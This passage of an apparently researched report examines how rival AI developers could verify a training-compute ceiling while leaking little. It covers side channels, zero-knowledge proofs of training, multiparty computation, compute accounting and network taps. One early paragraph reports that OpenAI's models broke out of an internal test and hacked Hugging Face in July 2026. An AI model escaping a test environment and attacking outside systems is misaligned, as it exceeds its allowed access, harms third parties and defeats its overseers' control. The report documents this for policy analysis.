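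These documents state what two companies intend to do, and both can change their policies. They do not prove that any company has cut safety work after learning that it was behind. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* treats Anthropic's revision as an effect of competition, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives". But Anthropic had another reason, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger burdensome measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI has greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which either fear of rivals or better testing tools could explain.

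OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is evidence to the contrary. In July its models broke out of an internal test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Rivals were close behind or ahead at the time. Still, two weeks of progress is worth only about half a point on Epoch's index, and OpenAI was responding to a serious public failure. The pause does not show whether it would accept a longer delay without such a failure.

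The public rankings can also alarm governments. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which still lagged behind the leading American models. Transformer describes a panic in Washington, where the administration reportedly considered sanctions on companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. As with Sputnik, the alarm came from something everyone could see, so a confidential compute check would not have prevented it. The reported response was a debate about sanctions, not a decision to test American models less carefully.

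### What a compliance record gives away

Even if the only announced result of a check is a pass, rivals may be able to infer hidden facts from other traces, such as dates, delays and requests. A trace that allows this is called a *side channel*.

Developers already reveal their progress when they publish the results of safety checks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework, meaning that the model might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks with little or no human guidance (Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI said that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the level below. Rivals therefore learned before Astra's release that it was probably a large step forward in cyber capabilities.

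The timing of a check can be public too. In July the news that the US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for release appeared in Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. Under a compute ceiling, similar events would reveal something about the size and timing of training runs:

| Trace | What a rival might infer | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date of a filing | When a run ended | Give every developer the same filing date |
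| Number of filings | How many large runs a developer has completed | Require one filing per period from everyone, even those with nothing to report |
| Time the check takes | How large the run was, or that the verifier had doubts | Announce all results on a fixed date |
| A failed check | That the developer is at or above the ceiling | Repeat the check privately before announcing a failure |
| A request to raise the ceiling | That the developer is close to it | Hold reviews on fixed dates and require a submission from everyone |
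| The first developer to reach the ceiling | Who has used the most compute | Do not announce when a developer reaches it |

The last three are the hardest to hide. A private second check protects an honest developer from a measurement error, but it gives a cheat more time. Requests to raise the ceiling are a particular problem for a scheme like Pachocki's, in which developers could pass each limit only after reaching a safety milestone. The first developer to claim the milestone would probably be one the limit was holding back. Whatever the verifier keeps secret, a developer that has reached the ceiling may visibly change its plans, for instance by hiring more algorithm researchers and cancelling a larger training cluster.

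Rivals can learn more by combining traces. Suppose that each developer must file as soon as a run ends, that the verifier publishes the dates of every filing and every pass, and that the time a check takes is proportional to the run's compute. Cedar knows that its own run used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and took 18 days to check. If the published dates show that Dogwood's check took between 19 and 20 days, Cedar can infer that Dogwood used between 9.5 and 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the bare pass was meant to hide Dogwood's total.

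Cedar can also use the filing dates to estimate how fast Dogwood can train. If Dogwood's previous filing was 90 days before this one, and it began the new run after that previous filing, it must have trained at least as fast as about 31,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Cedar now knows that Dogwood has almost no room left under the ceiling, but that it could train another model of the same size within three months.

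Fixed dates would prevent both inferences. All four developers could file on the last day of each quarter, whether or not they had trained anything, and the verifier could announce every result exactly four weeks later. Cedar would see four filings and four passes each quarter, but could not tell whether Dogwood's check had taken two days or 20, or whether Dogwood's run had ended in January or March. Empty filings would have to look the same from outside as full ones, including in size, so that Cedar could not tell them apart.

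The drawback is slower detection. A developer that broke the ceiling on the first day of a quarter could go unnoticed for about 17 weeks. In that time, the 30,000 H100s from the earlier example could perform another 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a whole run at the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that such delays can make restraint harder to sustain. Monthly filing would cut the longest delay to about eight weeks. Because every developer would still file every time, rivals would learn nothing new from the extra filings about developers that passed, but they could date a failing developer's breach more precisely.

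## Cryptographic proofs that a training run stayed under the ceiling

In principle, a developer could use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to prove that a training run stayed under the ceiling without revealing anything else to the verifier. Physicists borrowed the idea of zero-knowledge proofs to compare warheads. Cryptographers have proved small pieces of training with these tools, but a full proof for a frontier model has been computationally impractical. A design from June 2026 would reduce the computation needed by checking a random sample of the work, but nobody has built it yet.

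### Fixing the record

A *commitment* is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. A developer can make one with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Finding two files with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so a developer that publishes the fingerprint of its training record cannot alter the record later without being caught.

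Someone can sometimes work out a number from its fingerprint. If Cedar hashed its total in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, a rival could hash every number from 1 to 100 and see which fingerprint matched. To prevent this, Cedar would attach a long random number to the total before hashing it.

Training records are very large, so a developer would arrange the fingerprints in a Merkle tree. A program hashes every entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. To reveal a single entry later, the developer supplies that entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree. A record with a billion entries requires about 30 fingerprints, and the other entries stay hidden.

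The basic protocol has four steps:

1. Before the run, the developer commits to its training program, its training data and the model's initial weights (the starting values of its parameters).
2. During the run, it commits to the results of every training step, in which the program feeds the model a batch of data and adjusts the weights.
3. Afterwards, it proves in zero knowledge that each step follows from the one before, that the operations in all the steps add up to a certain total, and that this total is no higher than the ceiling.
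4. The verifier checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one that shows that a developer correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, and reveals nothing more about either. To verify a ceiling, the proof must also show that the run's total compute stayed under it. The verifier sees only cryptographic fingerprints of the model and dataset, and whether the proof passed.

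### Proving that a hidden number is small enough

The claim that the total is below the ceiling needs a *range proof*, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. In units of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling is 100 and Cedar's total is 90, so Cedar has 10 units left. Seven binary digits can represent any whole number from 0 to 127, and 10 is 0001010, or 8 + 2. Cedar commits to each digit separately and proves two things:

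- Each digit is 0 or 1. Cedar shows that digit × (1 − digit) = 0, which is true only of those two numbers.
- The digits, multiplied by 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to 100 minus the committed total. Some kinds of commitment let anyone add the hidden numbers without opening them, so the verifier can check this without learning any of the digits.

A developer with a total of 104 would have −4 units left. No choice of seven digits adds up to −4, so the developer could not complete the proof. Dogwood, with only 2 units left, uses seven digits as Cedar does, and the two proofs look alike. Counting single operations instead of units of 10²⁴ would take 87 digits, and the proof would still be very small.

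Proving that the total is true is much harder, because the proof has to cover the training itself. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). With Freivalds' algorithm, a verifier can check such a product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, r, and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B.

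Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (2, 3), both sides of the check equal (104, 236). If the developer had claimed 51 instead of 50, the right-hand side would be (104, 239) and the check would fail. The check would miss this false claim only if the second number in r were zero, which has a one-in-a-billion chance if the verifier draws that number at random from a billion possibilities.

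That chance is the small error that soundness allows. The verifier must choose r after the developer commits to C, because a developer that knew r in advance could pick a false C that passed.

### What earlier proofs cost

A verifier can check a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this is because AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proof systems work with whole numbers of up to about 256 bits. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the proving program allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The program fits on one chip only because it handles the layers one at a time.

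Training is harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it is long, often randomised, and carries its state from one step to the next (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). The first attempts were therefore small. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports the resources needed for a 2023 proof by Garg and colleagues for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkDL* (2023) proved updates to a small neural network. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues report the resources needed for Abbaszadeh and colleagues' Kaizen system. Xia and colleagues report the resources needed for VeriLoRA, a recent system for fine-tuning.

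| System | What it proved | Time to train and prove, or to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | One pass over 262,144 items, logistic regression | 72 seconds |
| zkDL | One update of a network with 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step of a language model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |

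These systems prove different things on different machines, so the times do not form a trend. VeriLoRA handles by far the largest models, but only for a kind of fine-tuning that changes a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed. Even so, proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. At that ratio, proving Cedar's 88-day run on the same number of chips would take about 240 years.

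Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by leaving training out of the proof. In their method, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks test passages, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This would be useful to a customer who doubted a company's claims, but it does not help verify a ceiling, because the auditor learns nothing about how much compute went into the model. The auditor also learns how good the model is, which bears on how the developer ranks against its rivals.

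Rounding causes another difficulty for the earlier proofs of training. AI chips round their results after each operation, so the order of additions can change the answer. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Freivalds' check does the additions in a different order from the chip, so it would reject an honest developer's results. The earlier systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one a developer's chips normally perform.

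### A design that checks a sample

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that the problem was the earlier methods rather than zero-knowledge proofs as such. They respond to two sceptical judgements. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wrote that such techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" like long training runs. By Peigné and colleagues' account, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation used for training.

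In the new design, the developer trains on ordinary chips with their ordinary rounding. The proof covers only a sample of the results, which the verifier chooses at random once the record is fixed:

1. The developer commits to a private description of its training procedure, its data, its initial weights and a maximum number of FLOP.
2. The verifier picks some training examples at random. The developer runs one real training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
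3. During the run, the developer's chips hash six tables of numbers in every layer of the model at every step. A device on the cables between servers separately hashes the traffic.
4. When the run ends, the verifier signs the record to close it. Only then does it reveal a random seed, to which it had committed before the run, and the seed determines which steps and entries the developer must prove.
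5. The developer reloads the weights for each chosen step, runs the step again and produces a proof that the chosen entries are correct and match the commitments.

A program inside the proof system redoes the selected calculations using the chip's rounding rules. The verifier sees neither the numbers nor the training procedure.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the entries in a table are false. Each entry the verifier picks has a 99 per cent chance of being true, so the chance that 4,605 picks all miss the false entries is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The verifier also samples the training steps. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 misses them all about four times in 100,000. A sample of that size would miss a single false step in a run of 100,000 steps 99 per cent of the time, but one step is only a hundred-thousandth of the compute.

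To enforce a ceiling, the proof for each step adds that step's operations to a running total and confirms that the total is still below the declared maximum. Peigné and colleagues consider how a developer might hide extra compute:

- It could train a larger model than it declared. The tables of weights would then have the wrong shape, and opening the commitment at one position would show this.
- It could train for more steps. The device on the cables would count more exchanges between servers than the record contains.
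- It could feed in more data. With twice the declared data, half the batches contain text that is missing from the commitment, so seven random checks catch the developer more than 99 per cent of the time. For 10 per cent more data, the verifier needs 49 checks.

By the same formula, smaller breaches take more checks to find, and catching an excess of 1 per cent would take about 460. The verifier can reduce the uncertainty that remains by running more checks, unlike the 5 per cent measurement error in the first section's example.

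### Estimated costs and what exists so far

Peigné and colleagues estimate the cost for a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with a $100 million training budget.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable | $1.6 million to $8.2 million |
| Hashing results during training | $0.5 million to $1.5 million |
| Proofs for a broad audit of the run | About $326,000 |
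| Proofs for a check of total compute only | $15,000 to $25,000 |

Sampling accounts for most of the saving. Proving every operation in one training step would take about 170 years on 1,024 chips at the speed the paper assumes. Proving only a sample of them takes about seven hours, and the verifier would request only a few such proofs.

The largest overhead comes from repeatability. A developer that reruns a training step has to get exactly the same digits, which the usual software does not guarantee. Peigné and colleagues found that ensuring this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using eight H100 chips, slowed training by 1.6 per cent with passages of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 per cent with passages of 8,192. Their tests left out a common arrangement in which the chips within a server share each multiplication. The only usable repeatable setting for that arrangement cut communication speed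 by 64 per cent, which could add another 6 to 10 per cent to the time per step. Peigné and colleagues expect the real effect to be smaller, because chips can calculate while they communicate.

How much computation the proofs would need has been calculated but not measured. No one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full training step for a language model in the arithmetic the chips use, even for a model with a million parameters. zkDL handled ten million parameters, but in whole numbers and for a simpler network. Peigné and colleagues call producing such a proof the riskiest of their 13 open problems, since a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. They think a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, or by mid-2029.

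Even then, the first version would cover only pre-training in a single data centre, and only for models that use all their parameters for every token. It wouldn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several sites, or models that use only some of their parameters at a time, such as DeepSeek's V3. Under a rule that counts all training, a developer could pass this check and exceed the ceiling afterwards.

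The storage requirement is also less certain than the cost table suggests. The paper allows for 81 terabytes, enough to keep the weights from 100 steps. But a verifier that reveals its choices only at the end can pick any step, and keeping the weights from every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81,000 terabytes. The developer could instead save the weights occasionally and recompute the steps in between. Alternatively, the verifier could audit the run in shorter windows, a variant the paper sketches without a full security analysis.

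Work on the design continues. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes a grant for one of the three researchers, whose first goal is to prove limits on pre-training compute. A separate team is to build prototypes. If the project fails, the applicant thinks the most likely reason will be that it found no protocol that is both affordable and robust against attack.

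Commitments are useful even without these proofs. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests that a developer commit to its computations as they happen and later bring the data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. The commitments would show that the data are genuine, and a program both sides had inspected would report only whether the developer had complied. This would avoid most of the computation needed for proofs, but the developer would have to put its secrets in a data centre that its rival helps to guard.

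### Asking whether anyone is above the ceiling

A group of developers could check together whether any of them is above the ceiling, instead of each proving its own case to a verifier. *Secure multiparty computation* lets them do this without revealing their totals to each other or to anyone else.

A simple version uses additive secret shares. Birch, Cedar and Dogwood have totals of 60, 90 and 98, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each developer splits its total into three shares, which are random-looking numbers that add up to the total, ignoring the thousands (1,090 counts as 90). It keeps one share and sends one to each rival.

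| Secret total | Share for Birch | Share for Cedar | Share for Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch: 60 | 412 | 873 | 775 |
| Cedar: 90 | 305 | 641 | 144 |
| Dogwood: 98 | 727 | 218 | 153 |
| Sum of the column | 444 | 732 | 72 |

Birch holds a share of 727 from Dogwood, but can't infer Dogwood's total from it because the other two shares could bring the sum to any number. Even Birch and Cedar together cannot work out Dogwood's total from the shares they hold. Each developer adds up the shares it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 1,248, and the sums are taken modulo 1,000, so the combined total is 248.

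That sum is correct, but it is the wrong thing to publish. Birch can subtract its own 60 and learn that Cedar and Dogwood used 188 between them. If both stayed within the ceiling of 100, each must have used at least 88, so Birch learns that it is last by at least 28. If Birch and Cedar share their totals, they can work out Dogwood's exactly. The sum also doesn't show whether all three complied, since 20, 98 and 130 also add up to 248, and 130 is over the ceiling.

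The developers also need to compare each total with 100, which takes more steps than adding. Each developer can add the shares it holds without communicating with the others. But whether a total exceeds 100 depends on all three shares, so no developer can tell from its own.

One solution is for the developers to share each binary digit of their totals separately. The larger of two numbers has a 1 at the first digit, from the left, where they differ. In eight digits, 100 is 01100100 and 98 is 01100010. They first differ at the sixth digit, where 98 has a 0, so 98 is smaller. A total of 104 would be 01101000, which first differs from 100 at the fifth digit and has a 1 there, so it is larger.

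To do this on hidden digits, the developers have to multiply them, for example to establish that all the earlier digits match and that this one does not. Multiplying two shared numbers produces terms that combine one developer's share with another's, so the developers must exchange messages. They can do so safely if they already hold shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, ab. To multiply x by y, they reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are. Then

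xy = ab + d × b + e × a + d × e

Each developer can calculate its share of the right-hand side, and one of them adds the last term. They use fresh random numbers for every multiplication. Comparing three totals of about 90 digits takes a few hundred multiplications, which is far less work than training.

At the end, each developer's result is a hidden flag f, which is 1 if its total is above the ceiling and 0 otherwise. The group calculates 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃), which is 1 if any developer's total is above the ceiling, and reveals only that number.

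This procedure keeps the totals private but doesn't verify them, so a developer could enter 95 when its real total is 130. To prevent this, each developer would have to prove that the number it enters is the one inside the commitment from its proof of training. The group comparison therefore still needs that proof, which takes a lot of computation. With the comparison, though, no single verifier has to learn which developer failed.

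### When a check fails

A developer that broke the ceiling cannot produce a valid proof, so the verifier will usually see a missing or invalid one. A lost disk can also leave a compliant developer without a valid proof. Under Peigné and colleagues' rules, a developer that cannot answer a sampled question fails, and the verifier does not substitute another question. Otherwise, a developer that cheated could refuse to answer the questions that would expose it.

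This rule can penalize honest developers because chips sometimes make silent errors. By the paper's estimate, a run the size of Llama 3.1's would have at least 120. If a developer repeats one of the affected steps correctly, the result won't match its commitment. If each error spoils one step in a run of 100,000 steps, a sample of 1,000 has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one spoiled step. A check of total compute alone might sample only ten steps, which lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. Distinguishing a faulty chip from cheating is another of the 13 open problems.

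With individual proofs, the verifier knows which developer failed and can investigate before telling anyone else. With the group comparison, everyone learns at once whether someone exceeded the ceiling, but not who. Suppose Dogwood had used 104 units. Birch and Cedar would each know that one of the other two had exceeded the ceiling. They could show each other their range proofs, which would identify Dogwood without revealing their totals. If only two developers took part, the honest one would know immediately that the other had exceeded the ceiling.

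If a check fails, the investigation that follows may reveal more than the check did. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to unclear results, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and then to more intrusive methods, which could end with inspectors reading the developer's code. They note that a test can return more than a yes or no, but that even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm. An honest developer with a faulty chip might therefore lose secrets that the proof had protected.

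### What a perfect proof still shows

A zero-knowledge proof hides only the data that the design keeps private. In Peigné and colleagues' design, the running total of FLOP is public at every step. That may suit a regulator, but it shows the developer's exact total to anyone who reads the proofs. The developer could instead keep the running total inside a commitment and finish with a range proof that it is under the ceiling.

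That change would not be enough, because the length of the run and the sizes of the proofs are also public, and the number of layers can be inferred from the record. Peigné and colleagues point out that regulators already receive such information. Publishing it would also give it to rivals, who could combine it into a rough estimate of the run's total compute.

Proving time can also reveal a model's size. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds to prove results for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Anyone who knew the hardware and timed the proof could tell the small models from the large one. The final proof in Peigné and colleagues' design is always about 200 kilobytes, so its size reveals little about the model, but proving time still grows with the number of layers.

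The remedy is for every developer to pad its proof so that it is as large and takes as long as the largest one the agreement allows. Alder, which used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would add blank steps, which don't count toward the total, until its record was as long as that of a run at the ceiling. It would also pad its tables to a standard size and deliver the proof after a fixed time. If proving time grows in proportion to compute, Alder would do five times as much proving as it otherwise needed. A newcomer that had used 10²² FLOP would do 10,000 times as much as it otherwise needed, which might require a subsidy or a separate class for small developers, though a separate class would reveal which developers were small.

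Sampling reduces the extra work that padding creates, since the number of questions does not depend on the length of the record. But four-fifths of Alder's record would be blank, so only a fifth of the questions would test real computation. To be equally sure about Alder, the verifier would have to ask every developer five times as many questions.

The device on the cables is harder to deal with, because it would record no traffic during a blank step, and the volume during a real step depends on the size of the model. Alder could send dummy traffic, but that would occupy its network for weeks. It might be better to seal the device so that its counts go only into the proof and the verifier never sees them. Both sides would then have to trust the sealed device, much as they would an information barrier. Padding the proof also doesn't hide the timing of filings, so those need fixed dates.

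### Runs that nobody declares

The main objection to all of these methods is that a proof about one run gives no information about any other. Dogwood could truthfully prove that its declared run used 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP while training a much larger model in a different building. The verifier would be wrong to conclude from that proof that Dogwood had complied.

Dogwood could also evade the ceiling with two declared runs, by starting the second from the first's finished weights and using another 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each run is under the ceiling, but the resulting model took 1.96 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In Peigné and colleagues' design, the developer commits to its initial weights but does not prove where they came from. The paper leaves that proof to a later version. An agreement could require the weights to come either from a public random seed or from an earlier declared run, whose compute would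 count toward the new run's total. The same question of origin arises for training data written by another model, if the rule counts the compute used to produce that data.

Proponents accept that cryptography cannot find an undeclared run by itself. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier has to check that declared uses of compute follow the rules, that the declarations account for all the work done in known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Proofs of training help only with the first check. Shavit's proposal, which predates the new design, addresses the other two. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, and an inspector could later ask the developer to match each snapshot to a declared run. Inspectors would also follow chips from the factory, so that no developer could assemble a large cluster from untracked chips.

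## Measurement at chips and data centres

A verifier looking for an undeclared run has to start with the machines. In *compute accounting*, the verifier calculates how much a cluster could have computed in a given period and subtracts the work the developer can explain. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the verifier can rule one out at that site. But the verifier needs to know the number of chips to do this, and that number is a clue to how far ahead or behind the developer is.

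### Explaining the chips' time

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. In 90 days the cluster performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer can leave at most 10²⁶ FLOP unexplained. It has to show that the other two thirds did not go into the same run, for example because that computation was used to answer customers' questions or train a smaller model.

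*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets a verifier check that it is accurate. The data centre then shows that the chip-hours not accounted for in the register are too few for a violation.

A careful verifier would ask the developer to explain more than two thirds of the chips' time. That figure assumes that the chips reach only 40 per cent of their top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer with better software could reach a higher percentage. At top speed the cluster could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the developer would have to explain 87 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a cluster can achieve as an unsolved research problem.

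Unexplained work also adds up over time and across sites. A developer that left 10²⁶ FLOP unexplained every quarter could have hidden a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP over a year. To rule out any year-long run above the ceiling, it would have to explain 92 per cent of its computing, even at the lower speed. A developer that left 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained at each of two data centres could have exceeded the ceiling by using both, so the verifier has to add up the unexplained work from all of a developer's sites.

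### What the number of chips reveals

Suppose that the four developers from the earlier example have the following numbers of chips, each working at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

| Developer | Chips | Most it could compute in 90 days | Share it must explain | Time to train a model at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 20,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None | 145 days |
| Birch | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 68% | 29 days |
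| Cedar | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 20% | 72 days |
| Dogwood | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 36% | 58 days |

Birch has the highest chip total, although its model used less training compute than Cedar's or Dogwood's. A rival that saw only the chip totals would therefore rank the models in the wrong order, but it would learn how fast each developer could train its next model. Under a ceiling, nobody can train a bigger model, so the developer that can try out ideas fastest may well take the lead.

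The share that a developer has to explain reveals its chip total to anyone who knows the ceiling and the speed of the chips. A verifier should therefore neither publish these shares nor exempt Alder from a check that the others have to pass. It could audit the same number of records from everyone, because the strength of a random sample depends on the number of records checked and hardly at all on the size of the cluster. The verifier would still know the chip totals, so secrecy would depend on who the verifier is and whom it tells.

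Compute accounting is also poor at detecting a small excess. Dogwood's declared run used 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its chips could perform the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP remaining below the ceiling in 28 hours. Accounting that leaves a third of the chips' time unexplained would not reveal a few days of extra training. It can rule out a large secret run, but the verifier needs other evidence to show that nobody secretly continued a declared run.

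### Snapshots from the chip's memory

In Shavit's early plan for gathering the evidence, a developer has to match snapshots of the weights in its chips' memory to the records of declared runs. In his example, software built into each chip would take a snapshot at a random moment about once every ten days and keep a hash of it. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.

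The inspectors would see only hashes of the weights and records. The developer would supply the originals to a computer cluster that both sides trusted, and the cluster would report whether they matched.

Inspectors would need to check only a small share of chips. By Shavit's formula, inspecting about 75 chips a year at a developer with 100,000 would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a year-long run that reached twice a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. He also estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in a world with ten million chips, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

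However, that chance applies only to runs that use at least twice the limit. Snapshots taken before a run passes the limit show no violation, and a run that barely passes it leaves few later snapshots. Shavit thought smaller breaches might matter little, because models improve slowly with extra compute. That is less reassuring when several developers are close together just below the limit.

Shavit's plan needs a directory of who owns each chip so that inspectors can choose chips at random. Rivals would learn more from this directory than from any other part of the plan, including the snapshots. Shavit wanted every participating government to be able to rely on the directory, and if those governments could read it, they would know each other's exact chip totals.

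Shavit offered only a high-level design. He had no proven way to detect a forged training record, and no way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, on the same chips. Many chips already sold also lacked the necessary security features. More recent designs therefore collect evidence outside the chip.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes placing devices called network taps on the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. Each tap hashes everything that passes and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the developer keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer feeds the matching data into isolated computers inside its own data centre. These computers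 repeat the computation the developer claims to have run and check that it gives the recorded result.

The main problem with an information barrier is that both sides have to trust one box. Cankaya would solve this with at least three sets of computers: one that the developer trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. All three receive the same data, and no result leaves until their outputs match. The sets share only simple parts, such as fused-glass splitters that divide a beam of light between two fibres. Either side can examine these parts under a microscope.

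If 3,000 randomly chosen records all prove correct, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false. This check cannot detect work that left no record. The design therefore also requires the developer to show that almost all the data leaving the cluster came from declared work, because a secret run is of little use if its results cannot leave the cluster.

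The verifier learns only the hashes and a short verdict, but the hashes could still hint at which developer is ahead. If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes shows how busy the cluster is. A tap that sent hashes at a constant rate, with dummies to fill the gaps, would hide this. The verifier's own computers could also leak one bit at a time by deliberately disagreeing with the others. Cankaya proposes agreeing on a maximum number of disagreements in advance and investigating if there are more.

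To verify a ceiling, the design collects far more than a count of operations. Cankaya expects that a total in FLOP will not be enough to catch secret AI development, and he wants evidence that identifies every piece of AI work, down to a single pass through a model. In a data centre that serves customers, this evidence includes their conversations. All of it can stay in the building, but the isolated computers also handle model weights and training data, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits to the verifier could matter.

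Several parts of a verification system already exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps, and Cankaya has reproduced a small language model's answers exactly, including the rounding. Training is harder to verify because its heaviest traffic stays inside the cluster. The verifier would have to put one boundary around all the chips in a training run or tap the cluster's internal cables, which carry far more data than those leaving it.

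Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed the device that would sit at the boundary. The device would also remove signals that a developer might hide in message timing or headers. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post about a version of the design called the Glass Perimeter, describes it as early-stage, with mostly engineering work remaining.

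The isolated computers may be harder to arrange. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things that still need building.

### Relying on the chip

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and keeps its data hidden even from the machine's owner. It can also sign a statement identifying the code it ran. Nvidia sells a version for its AI chips called Confidential Computing. In principle, such a chip could count its own operations, and a cluster of these chips could sign a statement that a run had stayed below the ceiling. The verifier would see only the statement and the signature.

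Functions built into chips could measure compute directly while revealing very little, a combination no other kind of measurement could match. Baker and colleagues think these functions could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But they depend on the chip being secure. Anyone who extracts its secret key can sign false statements, and a hidden flaw could expose the developer's weights and data as well as how much compute it used.

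That makes these chips a poor basis for an agreement between hostile states. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-funded government. Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to building general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. He points out that researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. He adds that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

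The objection is weaker when a single government is checking companies in its own country. Four American developers and their regulator might accept the same American chip, since none would expect the manufacturer to help one developer cheat the others. They would still have to worry about a developer tampering with the chips in its own building.

Putting a separate secure processor beside the AI chip would avoid redesigning the chip. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one such device in under two years and then add it to existing hardware.

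### Small groups of chips with slow connections

A verifier can also leave the software alone and limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into *pods* of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection is enough for answering customers, because questions and answers are short. But chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, so it would be hard to combine pods for a large training run.

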